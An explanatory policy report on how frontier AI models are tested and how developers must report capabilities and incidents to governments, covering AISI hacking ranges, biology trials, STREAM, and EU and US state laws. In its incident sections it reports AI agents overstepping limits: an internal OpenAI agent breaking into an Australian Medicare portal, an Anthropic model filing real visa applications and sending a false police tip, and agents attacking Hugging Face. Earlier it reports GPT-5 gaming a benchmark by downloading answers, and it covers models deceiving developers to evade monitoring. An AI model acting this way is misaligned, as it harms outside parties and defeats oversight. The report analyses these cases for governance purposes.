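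AISI then tested a newer version of the same model. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. The rise from three successes to six on The Last Ones is weak evidence by itself, since two equally capable models would differ by at least that much more than a third of the time by chance. The successes on Cooling Tower make it more likely that the newer version is more capable. A developer that tested the earlier version and released the later one would have relied on outdated results.

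By December 2026, AISI had built a harder range, Zero Energy, in consultation with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The range has stronger security controls, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run with their safeguards disabled.

| Model | Range | Completed |
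|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

An unrelated technical fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, was the baseline. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 attempts imply, at 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least 78% on this range. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computation.

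That 78% applies only to the network as AISI set it up. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that a setup error gave the model a head start and that no security team was watching the network. More runs would make the estimate more precise but would not remove either problem.

### How a properly run test can mislead

Weak elicitation may have lowered the results of the biology trial. Of the participants with AI models, 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped the model diagnose the problem. Zhang found that models working alone often did better than novices using them. A study of novices can accurately measure what they achieved and still underestimate what more skilful users could do with the same model.

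Evaluators sometimes limit a model on purpose. AISI tracks progress over time with a set of shorter hacking tasks, and allows only 2.5 million tokens for each. AISI says this limit understates what the models can do but makes results comparable between years. A regulator can use the scores to measure a trend, but would be wrong to treat them as the models' maximum ability.

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so highly that it can no longer distinguish between them. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks in AISI's set on every attempt, even with the token limit. In biology, a low score used to be reassuring, because a model that did worse than experts was unlikely to be very dangerous. But in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialties, as a co-author of the biology trial recalls in a post for METR (2026).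 A high score on such a test doesn't rule out the danger, but it also doesn't prove that a novice could use the model to make a virus.

Harder tests can also saturate quickly. Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI had expected Zero Energy to challenge models for much longer than it did.

A score can also be too high. When CAISI examined records of models attempting Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, it found three cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5 had solved a task by finding the answer online, and one in which o3 had. In an example NIST published with these findings, GPT-5 downloaded someone else's write-up of the challenge. The final score would not reveal this, so an evaluator also has to read what the model did.

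Developers can choose benchmarks that suit their models. The Chinese company DeepSeek's V4 model seemed roughly equal to the leading American models on the benchmarks that DeepSeek selected for its report. CAISI found that V4 did worse on some tests that DeepSeek had not reported. According to NIST, CAISI had chosen its benchmarks in advance, so it could not select them based on the results.

Even a well-chosen task may differ from the real harm. On The Last Ones, a model could set off security alerts without consequences, whereas an attacker on a real network might be discovered and shut out. The same system can also perform differently in two real places. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run an office vending machine. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters it lost more than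 $1,000 and gave away a games console.

A model may also behave differently if it recognises the test.

A result can become outdated even if the model doesn't change. Other companies may build tools that make it more useful, and users may learn better ways to work with it. In the biology trial, participants struggled to assemble DNA partly because the models often gave them incorrect sequences. Hong and colleagues note that Biomni Lab, a specialised biology system that appeared after the trial, makes far fewer errors when analysing sequences. A group with that tool might have done better at the task that most limited the novices.

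Trials with human volunteers are especially prone to this problem because they are slow. The biology trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year to prepare and run. Four new frontier models came out while it was under way. Developers usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so they can't run such a trial each time. The co-author writing for METR proposes running a large trial about every six months and using benchmarks to test each new model in between.

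That schedule depends on developers being able to strengthen safeguards after release if a trial reveals a danger. They can't do this reliably for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and keep.

### What a passed test supports

A passed test supports a limited claim about one version of a model under the conditions that the evaluators tested. The biology trial doesn't support the statement "AI models cannot help novices make viruses." It supports something closer to this:

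In summer 2025, novices who used leading AI models in an equipped laboratory for eight weeks did not complete a three-part virus-building exercise significantly more often than novices who had only the internet. The trial could not rule out a success rate 2.6 times as high among the AI users.

Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they worked on separate tasks rather than one continuous project. The trial therefore can't show whether a novice could do the whole job, with or without AI. It also didn't test experts, and a model that adds little for a beginner might save a trained team months of work. A trial with expert teams would be harder to run because there are fewer such teams and their success is harder to define.

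AISI similarly limited its conclusion about Mythos Preview. It said the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it access, but that the test could not show whether it could attack well-defended ones. Zero Energy later provided some evidence on better-protected networks, though these also had no active defenders.

A developer can support a broader claim by combining several kinds of evidence. Suppose a model does badly on laboratory planning tasks even with extensive elicitation, experts find little value in its advice, and a trial shows no large benefit for novices. Together, these results make a stronger case than any one of them could, because each test has different weaknesses. But if all three tests used the same outdated version of the model, they would share a serious weakness.

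### Reporting standards that expose weak tests

An outsider can discover most of these faults only if the developer reports how it ran the test. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks. They developed it with 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. It has 28 criteria in six groups:

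- **Threat relevance:** which harm the test concerns, which results would suggest or rule out a dangerous ability, and an example question with its answer.
- **Test construction and scoring:** the number and type of questions, how the evaluators created the marking criteria, and how people or software graded the answers.
- **Elicitation:** the exact version of the model, the safeguards active during the test, and the techniques used to bring out its ability.
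- **Model performance:** typical scores, the number of runs, measures of uncertainty and results under other conditions.
- **Baseline:** how well people did and how the evaluators recruited them, or why a human comparison was not suitable.
- **Interpretation:** what the developer concluded, what evidence would have changed its mind, and how long staff had to consider the results before release.

Suppose a developer writes only that its model "performed below expert level on a virology benchmark". Under STREAM, the developer would have to say who the experts were, such as practising virologists or biology students. Details of how it elicited the model's answers might show that the model had refused a third of the questions because its safeguards were on. If the experts scored 42% and the model 40% on a 50-question test, the reported uncertainty would show that the difference meant very little.

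The interpretation criteria can reveal problems that even a detailed description of the test would miss. Under one criterion, the developer should describe notable disagreements over what the results mean. Under another, it should predict how the model's successors are likely to perform, which would show readers that a reassuring result may not last.

Some details, such as an example question about a dangerous pathogen, could help people misuse a model. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers leave these out of the public report, give them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that body. The public would then know that someone outside the company had seen the missing information.

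STREAM assesses the quality of the report, not of the test. A developer could describe a poor test in full and meet every criterion, although readers could then see how poor it was. The first version covers only benchmarks, with preliminary advice on human uplift studies in an appendix.

NIST has been drafting guidance on how to run the tests. It sought comments on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* until March 2026. In November it published a draft on uplift studies, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), and is accepting comments until 22 February 2027.

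## Reporting capabilities and limitations to a government

A developer that has tested a model may have to tell a government what it found. A legislature that imposes this duty must decide what developers report, which body receives the reports, how early they are due and who else may read them.

### Executive Order 14110

In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private industry for national defence.

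Companies had to report their current and planned training runs, who held the model's weights, how they protected the runs and weights from attackers, and the results of red-team (adversarial) tests. Anyone with a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) notes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that the order never required companies to run specific evaluations or to report that a particular capability had emerged. NIST was to write guidance on red-teaming. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on four subjects: making biological weapons easier to obtain, finding and exploiting software flaws, influencing real or virtual events, and self-replication. A company that had run no tests on one of these subjects had nothing to report on it.

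The Commerce Department later proposed a detailed reporting rule covering model development, cybersecurity and red-team results, according to Capital Brief's *US targets AI risks with mandatory reporting*. It had not finished the rule when President Donald Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. The successor order, reproduced in the U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*, required officials to review everything agencies had done under the old one. A president can withdraw a reporting duty that rests on an executive order, whereas the European and state duties rest on legislation.

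### What developers report now

The EU model report is the most demanding of the current documents. According to METR, the developer must describe the model's architecture, capabilities and intended operation, explain how it identified, analysed and reduced systemic risks, and report what outside evaluators did. It must also justify its conclusion that the remaining risk is acceptable, and the Code of Practice requires it to state the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The developer must also explain how it elicited the model's abilities and include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so officials can read some of what the model did as well as its score.

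Article 53 of the EU AI Act also covers general-purpose models below the systemic-risk threshold. Each developer must keep technical documentation that includes the model's training and testing process and its evaluation results, but the AI Office receives this only if it asks. The developer must also give documentation to firms that build products on the model, so that they have "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. Developers of most open-source models are exempt from both duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

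A bank that builds a loan assistant, for example, needs to know whether the underlying model makes mistakes with long tables of figures. The Act's minimum list for such firms covers the model's intended tasks, its architecture, the size of input it can accept and its training data, but not its test results. A developer could supply every item on the list and not tell the bank about the problem, although the developer would then struggle to show that it had met the broader requirement. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that AI agents widen these knowledge gaps between the company that makes a model, the firm that builds on it and the organisation that uses the result.

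The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, or SB 53, requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report with the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses, any restrictions on use and a way to contact the company. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement and other steps it took under its framework. Neither list has a general category for capabilities and limitations. A large developer can put all this information in a longer document, such as the system card that many companies already publish with a model.

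A California report therefore covers capabilities only as far as they bear on catastrophic risk. It would not have to mention a model's tendency to invent legal citations, or anything about training data. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* considers the lack of training data information a significant gap because a model's behaviour depends so heavily on the data. Article 53, by contrast, requires a public summary of the training content.

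Developers publish the transparency report on their websites and do not send California's government a separate copy. Large developers do send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. These summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and reports to the office. An earlier version of the bill would have made the internal-use assessments public, but amendments made them confidential, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025).

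New York and Illinois keep the public report and the internal-use summaries. New York mainly adds requirements on how detailed frameworks must be and how quickly developers must report incidents. Illinois will have auditors check that developers published the required summaries. From 2027 it will also bar large developers from operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The penalty for operating without one or submitting false information will be $1,000 a day.

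| Duty | Recipient | When | Test information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (rescinded) | Commerce Department | From the planning of a training run onwards | Results of relevant red-team tests |
| EU model report | AI Office | Before the model goes on the market | Methods, results, samples and a justification of the risk |
| EU Article 53 documentation | AI Office, on request; firms that build on the model | Kept up to date | Evaluation results for the AI Office; capabilities and limitations for the firms |
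| California transparency report | The public | On or before the day of deployment | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments (large developers only) |
| California internal-use summary | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use |

### Choosing the recipient and the date

The EU created a specialist office to receive reports. The American states use existing bodies that mainly do other work: California's emergency office, New York's financial regulator and Illinois's emergency management agency. An emergency office is equipped to respond to a disaster, but it has less reason to employ people who can judge an evaluation of a model's hacking ability.

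Recent proposals in Congress favour the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). A bill that the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026) announced in March would have the FTC consult NIST and others, then specify what information developers must give the commission and what they must publish. In September, Gold (2026) reported on a Senate measure that would also have the FTC enforce disclosure. The FTC has experience of catching companies that mislead the public, but it would need help from NIST or CAISI to judge the tests themselves.

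In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt and Brass propose that developers report safety-critical information to other companies and civil society as well as to governments. For instance, if a company reports a way around its safeguards, its competitors can check whether their own models have the same weakness.

The timing of a report determines what a government can still do in response. Imagine that a company finishes training a model above 10²⁶ operations in March, lets its staff use it from April and sells it from September. Under Executive Order 14110, federal officials would have heard about the training run before it began. The European Commission would also learn of the model early, because the AI Act requires a developer to notify it within two weeks of knowing that a model will reach the EU threshold. But the model report, with the test evidence, may not arrive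 until September. California's emergency office might receive a summary of the risks from internal use around the end of June, if the company has assessed them. The public would not see any results until staff had used the model for five months.

Hastings-Woodhouse suggests three triggers for reporting: a fixed interval has passed, effective compute (computation adjusted for better algorithms) has grown by a set amount, or a model has shown any capability on a list. The proposal concerns a hypothetical government-run AI project, but a legislature could apply the same triggers to companies. In 2025, OpenAI's own policy called for new evaluations each time effective compute grew twofold, Anthropic's each time it grew fourfold, and Google DeepMind's each time it grew sixfold. Over a sixteenfold increase, OpenAI would run four rounds of tests, Anthropic two and Google DeepMind one.

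Hastings-Woodhouse would also set the threshold at which developers must report a capability well below the level at which the risk becomes unacceptable, so that officials have time to respond. Separate rules require faster reporting of incidents and other urgent dangers.

### One test result, reported twice

The value of a report depends on its detail as much as on its date. In this invented example, a developer gives its new model, Heron, 30 attempts to take control of a simulated company network. All 30 fail. The company could report the result like this:

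> We tested Heron's cyber capabilities extensively with leading internal and external experts. Heron did not complete an end-to-end attack on a simulated corporate network. We conclude that it does not significantly increase catastrophic cyber risk, and we have deployed it with robust safeguards.

Or it could write this:

> Heron failed to take control of a simulated company network in 30 attempts. It completed an average of 11 of the attack's 24 steps, and 17 in its best attempt. Our previous model averaged 6. We turned off Heron's safeguards and gave it standard hacking tools, and two engineers spent three days improving its instructions. We did not train it further for the task. We stopped each attempt at 10 million tokens, when eight of the 30 were still making progress. We discarded two further attempts because the network crashed. With no successes in 30 attempts, the true success rate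 on this network could be as high as 9.5%, at 95% confidence, and we can't estimate the rate on others. Heron often lost track of passwords it had already found. A simple note-taking tool might solve this, but we did not try one. We also did not test teams of agents, networks with active defenders or industrial equipment. An outside firm reviewed our plan but did not run the test.

An official who reads the first version learns that the model failed and that the company is not worried. The official learns much more from the four headings added in the second version. The elicitation details show that the token limit partly caused the failures, so the official can ask for the eight unfinished attempts to be rerun with a higher limit. The uncertainty figure shows that an attacker who could try many times might still succeed. The list of untested areas shows how little the "external experts"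 did. The note about passwords may matter most, because a user could fix that weakness in an afternoon, and Heron might then complete the attack.

The comparison with the previous model is also useful, because a rise in the average from 6 steps to 11 in one generation suggests that the next model could finish the task. The official might then ask to hear about that model earlier.

The first version could well satisfy California's requirement to summarise the assessment and its results, since SB 53 sets no minimum level of detail. The attorney general might argue that the paragraph's conclusion is materially misleading, and the company would reply that it wrote in good faith. The same paragraph would not be enough for an EU model report, which must explain the elicitation and include samples.

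Companies' annual reports suggest that vague disclosure is common when the law lets companies decide how much detail to give. *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski, 2026) used language models to classify 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 companies listed in the UK. The share that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025, but only 4.3% of the 2025 reports contained a disclosure that Jaworski classed as substantive. Only seven of the 9,821 reports disclosed actual harm. Agreement between the models' classifications and those of human readers was moderate, but classification errors alone can't explain a tenfold gap between mentions and substantive disclosures. Most of these companies use AI instead of building it.

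Vague reports would also undermine the main argument for SB 53. Singer, Bateman and colleagues defend the law as a way to generate evidence for later policy, but Heron's first report contains almost none. Critics doubt that even good disclosure is enough. Stanford Law School points out that financial disclosure did not prevent the 2008 crash, and Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argued similarly in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025).

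### Trade secrets, public records and theft

Developers have good reasons to keep parts of a detailed report private. A competitor could learn from a description of the model's architecture, and a criminal could learn from Heron's trouble with passwords. Legislatures mostly deal with this through a fuller version for officials and a shorter one for the public.

California's SB 53 lets a developer redact its published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information, and keep the full text for five years. No official approves the redactions beforehand, and the law does not expressly let the emergency office demand the full text, so the five-year rule mainly preserves evidence for a later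 lawsuit.

A rival or a journalist might try to obtain the confidential version through a freedom-of-information request. California has exempted internal-use summaries from its Public Records Act. The federal Freedom of Information Act already exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information, and the EU AI Act requires officials to respect the confidentiality of what they receive.

These protections also prevent people outside the government from checking whether officials are acting on what they read. From January 2027, California's emergency office must produce a yearly report with anonymised information about critical safety incidents, but SB 53 doesn't require the report to include anything from the internal-use summaries. The law lets the office pass incident and whistleblower reports to the Legislature, the governor and the federal government, but has no similar provision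 for the summaries. A legislature could reduce this problem by requiring an aggregate report on the summaries.

Theft is harder to prevent. A government that collects full reports from every developer will have one archive describing the most dangerous abilities of all the leading models and the weaknesses in their safeguards. Reports under Executive Order 14110 would also have included the locations of the largest computing clusters and the measures protecting the models' weights. California requires its emergency office to restrict access to staff with "a specific need to know" and to protect the reports from outsiders, but a small state office is unlikely to be as secure as an intelligence agency.

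The simplest protection is for the government to hold less of the sensitive material. California requires only summaries. Illinois lets developers require auditors to read sensitive material on company premises without copying it, and a government could accept the same conditions for its own staff. Heron's developer might file its results and have officials read the full transcripts at its offices. In an investigation, however, the company would control the evidence against itself, so the law would need to require it to preserve the records.

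### Agencies without enough expert readers

A report is little use to an agency that can't understand it. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that governing AI agents takes deep technical expertise and expensive institutions, which governments are struggling to provide. Specialists are also in demand elsewhere. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the report *Trust but Verify* with Singer, Bateman and colleagues, has since joined California's emergency office, and his co-author Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar has gone to Anthropic.

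The number of readers a government needs depends on the scope of its law. If five to ten American companies develop frontier AI, as Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate, California will receive 20 to 40 internal-use summaries a year, which a few good analysts could read. The EU's lower threshold could produce far more work. Kumar and Manning forecast 103 to 306 models above that threshold by the end of 2028. If each had a model report that took one expert four weeks to examine, the AI Office would need 9 to 27 years of expert time, assuming 45 working weeks a year. It could reduce that by concentrating on the most capable models and those that differ most from their predecessors.

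More funding would help, and Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* recommends that Congress give CAISI at least $84 million a year. Illinois will make large developers pay a share of the cost of administering its law. A standard format would also help, because officials could compare Heron's 11 steps with other models' scores without first working out how each company counted. But a short form with fixed boxes might leave no room for the unexpected remark about a note-taking tool, so a sensible format would combine standard figures with open-ended questions about failures and doubts.

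Even an unread report has some value. The company's staff have to gather the evidence to write it, and if something goes wrong later, investigators can find out what the company knew and when.

### Free-speech challenges in the United States

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it, so businesses can use it to challenge disclosure laws. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a case about lawyers' advertising, the Supreme Court set a lenient test for rules that require businesses to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about their services. Courts apply stricter tests to other compelled speech, and judges disagree about how broadly the lenient test applies.

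Two 2024 decisions from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, are a warning to anyone drafting an AI reporting law. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court held that the state probably could not force social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it reached a similar conclusion about a law that required online businesses to assess the risk that their services would expose children to harmful content and plan how to reduce it. The businesses did not have to publish those assessments, only give them to the attorney general on request, so confidentiality alone may not protect an AI reporting law.

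An AI developer could argue that requiring a summary of catastrophic risk also forces it to give an opinion on a disputed subject. California could reply that the two earlier laws made companies take positions on other people's lawful speech, while SB 53 concerns the safety of a product and what its maker found when testing it. The number of attempts, the score and the state of the safeguards are facts.

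That reply is fairly strong for test results. It is weaker for a duty like the EU's, which requires a developer to argue that a risk is acceptable, because whether a risk is acceptable is plainly a judgement. An American legislature could lower the legal risk by requiring only the facts and letting the developer add its own interpretation. The law could still require nearly everything in Heron's second report, but officials would lose the right to demand the company's reasons for going ahead.

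### Disclosing how AI builds new models

Existing reports describe models that are finished or that staff are already using, but contain much less about how AI is used to make the next one. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to the US Senate that neither lawmakers nor the public had meaningful insight into what advanced models could do. The following month, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

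The organisation had described such a system in its August blueprint for federal law, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026). The blueprint covers companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. It adapts the rules for companies listed on US stock exchanges, which file quarterly reports and prompt notices of major events. Each developer would report every quarter on how far it had automated its research, and again within four business days of discovering a material change.

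The blueprint favours figures that an auditor can check, such as the share of computing power that goes to AI systems working on their own and the share of those systems' work that a person reviews. If AI agents made 50,000 changes to a company's software in a quarter and engineers examined 1,000 of them, the company would report a review rate of 2%. It would also have to show whether reviewers had enough time and information to judge the work, and whether they could intervene before the changes took effect. Companies would have to use their own methods to estimate quantities such as the human research hours that AI replaced, so these estimates would only supplement the checkable figures.

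Americans for Responsible Innovation gives three reasons for treating automated AI research separately. It could speed up progress in every other dangerous capability, and human oversight tends to shrink as automation grows. Reports on it would also provide evidence on whether automation leads to runaway acceleration or soon stalls. Experts disagree on this, and most of the data is inside the companies. The Institute for Progress also wants Congress to legislate for transparency about automated AI research. OpenAI acknowledges in *A blueprint for a federal framework* that it sees early signs of AI accelerating AI development.

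The figures would need careful interpretation. A company could devote half its computing power to autonomous experiments that discover nothing, while a rival's agents make one important improvement using 1% of its own. Companies might also classify the same work differently unless the regulator defined the categories precisely.

The filings would be commercially valuable, so the blueprint would keep them confidential and exempt protected material from freedom-of-information requests. Developers would publish summaries covering only safety, evaluation and oversight, and the government would publish an aggregate report every year. A developer could face penalties for knowingly false statements or missing records, but not merely for making a truthful disclosure or for an error it corrected in good faith. This protection gives a company less reason to hide bad news, although the regulator could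 still respond to a worrying report by demanding more information or tightening its next safety standards.

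## Reporting incidents and newly found dangers

An unexpected event triggers the duty to report an incident, so a developer can't plan the report around a release date or the end of a quarter, as it can with a routine report. The deadline starts to run once the developer discovers the event, when staff may not yet know why the model acted as it did, whom it affected or whether the behavior is continuing. A legislature therefore has to decide which events count, when the reporting period starts and how the developer should fill the gaps in its first report.

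The duty to report incidents is procedural, even though a bad result usually triggers it. A developer whose model causes a death complies by reporting the death on time. Such duties are recent, and *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that only China and the EU had adopted them for general-purpose AI as of July 2025.

### Definitions and deadlines

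California's SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident", which can take four forms:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or copies them, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour don't count.

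According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), New York and Illinois use essentially the same definition with a shorter deadline. In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The Code of Practice sets specific deadlines.

| Rule | Event | Deadline | Recipient |
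|---|---|---|---|
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York (from 2027) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois (from 2027) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General |
| All three states | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | An appropriate authority, such as the police |
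| EU Code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | AI Office |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days | AI Office |
| EU Code | Death of a person | 10 days | AI Office |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | AI Office |

Under the Code, a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm can be enough to require a report, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), so a company can't wait for proof. The Code also allows reports with incomplete facts. The company must send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports must cover the root cause and the chain of events.

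California asks for much less: the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. The state laws don't specify what investigation must follow a report or what evidence the developer must keep, as LaRoche (2026) argues in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*.

The definitions of a reportable incident matter even more than the deadlines. If thieves copy a frontier model's weights but nobody has yet been hurt, the three states do not count the theft as a critical safety incident, even though the thieves can now remove the safeguards and run the model anywhere. If they use it to injure someone two years later, the developer will then have to report the theft, long after officials had their best chance of tracing the copy. A company that has signed the EU Code would have five days to report the theft.

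However, the EU rule has a weak legal basis. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. It doesn't mention stolen weights. The European Commission says that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but Fischer and Presta note that this guidance isn't binding. A company that has not signed the Code, such as Meta, could dispute it.

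The OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 fell below California's threshold. Herbosch considers it reportable in the EU, but Fischer and Presta find this unclear because it caused none of the harms listed in the AI Act. OpenAI reported it to the AI Office anyway, and in August it asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*). The AI Office later judged the company's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. By the end of November, no escape by an AI agent had clearly met California's definition.

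A narrow definition has some advantages. Officials can confirm an injury more easily than a "loss of control", and a small emergency office can read a few serious reports properly. But if the law requires reports only after someone is injured, officials can't use earlier failures to prevent injuries.

### What the White House required in October 2026

On 9 October 2026, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, announced that developers "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair the harm. Anthropic had just told the government that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through a live State Department website during testing. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) says the model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but found the real one when the practice version failed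 to load. The department processed none of the applications.

The statement reads like a legal order, but it cites no statute and doesn't define an incident. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, print it in full and note that it didn't make clear what enforcement or penalties would follow if a company failed to report. It refers to an agreement that leading developers had signed with President Trump. Eastland (2026), in *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*, describes the agreement as nonbinding, while Trump called it "morally binding". At the end of November, Fischer and Presta still found no federal law that clearly required companies to report such events.

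The demand therefore put political pressure on companies but created no enforceable duty to report. Companies still had reason to comply, because the government had shown that it could hurt them without a reporting law. According to CSIS, it had used an export control directive in June to block non-US citizens' access to two Anthropic models.

A week after the statement, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary guidance that defines incidents much more broadly than the states do. Hoefer explains that a "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise its operator's limits or oversight, even if they affect nobody outside the company. An event is not primarily a control incident if an attacker directed the agent, for example by hiding instructions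 in a web page.

The guidance separately defines a near miss, an event that stopped short of a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Hoefer thinks the visa applications look much like a control incident. The binding state definition would probably not cover them, since they injured nobody. The voluntary American rules are therefore broader than the binding ones.

### The Medicare breach

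In June 2026 OpenAI was running an internal agent without the usual safeguards of its public models and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages released in the Australian parliament:

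- **19 June:** The agent breaches the portal.
- **12 August:** By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".
- **10 September:** OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public.
- **11 September:** Staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
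- **15 September:** The agency confirms that the portal has a vulnerability.

The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials learned of the breach nine days after the email. Australia's prime minister said disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). OpenAI apologised and accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. It said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patients' records or personal information.

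A shorter legal deadline would have solved only part of this problem. OpenAI took 83 days to notify the agency, and 54 of them passed before 12 August, the date by which it had documented the breach. A 72-hour deadline starting that day would have required a report by 15 August, 57 days after the breach, and California's 15-day deadline would have required one by 27 August. Neither deadline would have applied, though, because the breach injured nobody and fell outside the state definition.

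Deadlines that start at discovery can also give a company a reason not to look for incidents. A developer that reviews its agents' records every day will discover more incidents, and have to file more reports, than one that reviews them twice a year. A legislature could address this by requiring developers to monitor their agents, or by counting the deadline from when a competent developer should have noticed the event. Anthropic was also slow to detect an incident. One of its models sent a false tip about a homicide to Philadelphia police in July, and the company found out in late September and told the police in early October.

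The Medicare email also went to the wrong place under a misleading label. It described a "security vulnerability", so it was queued with ordinary tips, although an AI agent had already used the vulnerability to get inside. State reporting laws wouldn't have fixed this, because they require developers to report to state officials, so an affected organisation abroad might not be told. A better rule would also require the developer to notify the victim and give the developer an official contact who is always on duty.

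An organisation attacked by an AI agent may not be able to tell whose agent it is, so GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends more reliable ways to attribute an agent's actions. It also recommends that reporting rules cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use (the Medicare agent was an internal one).

### Dangerous discoveries that are not incidents

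A model can reveal a serious danger while doing what its developer asked. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) published *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, after telling the US government about weaknesses that their models had found in cryptography, the mathematics that protects data and messages. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

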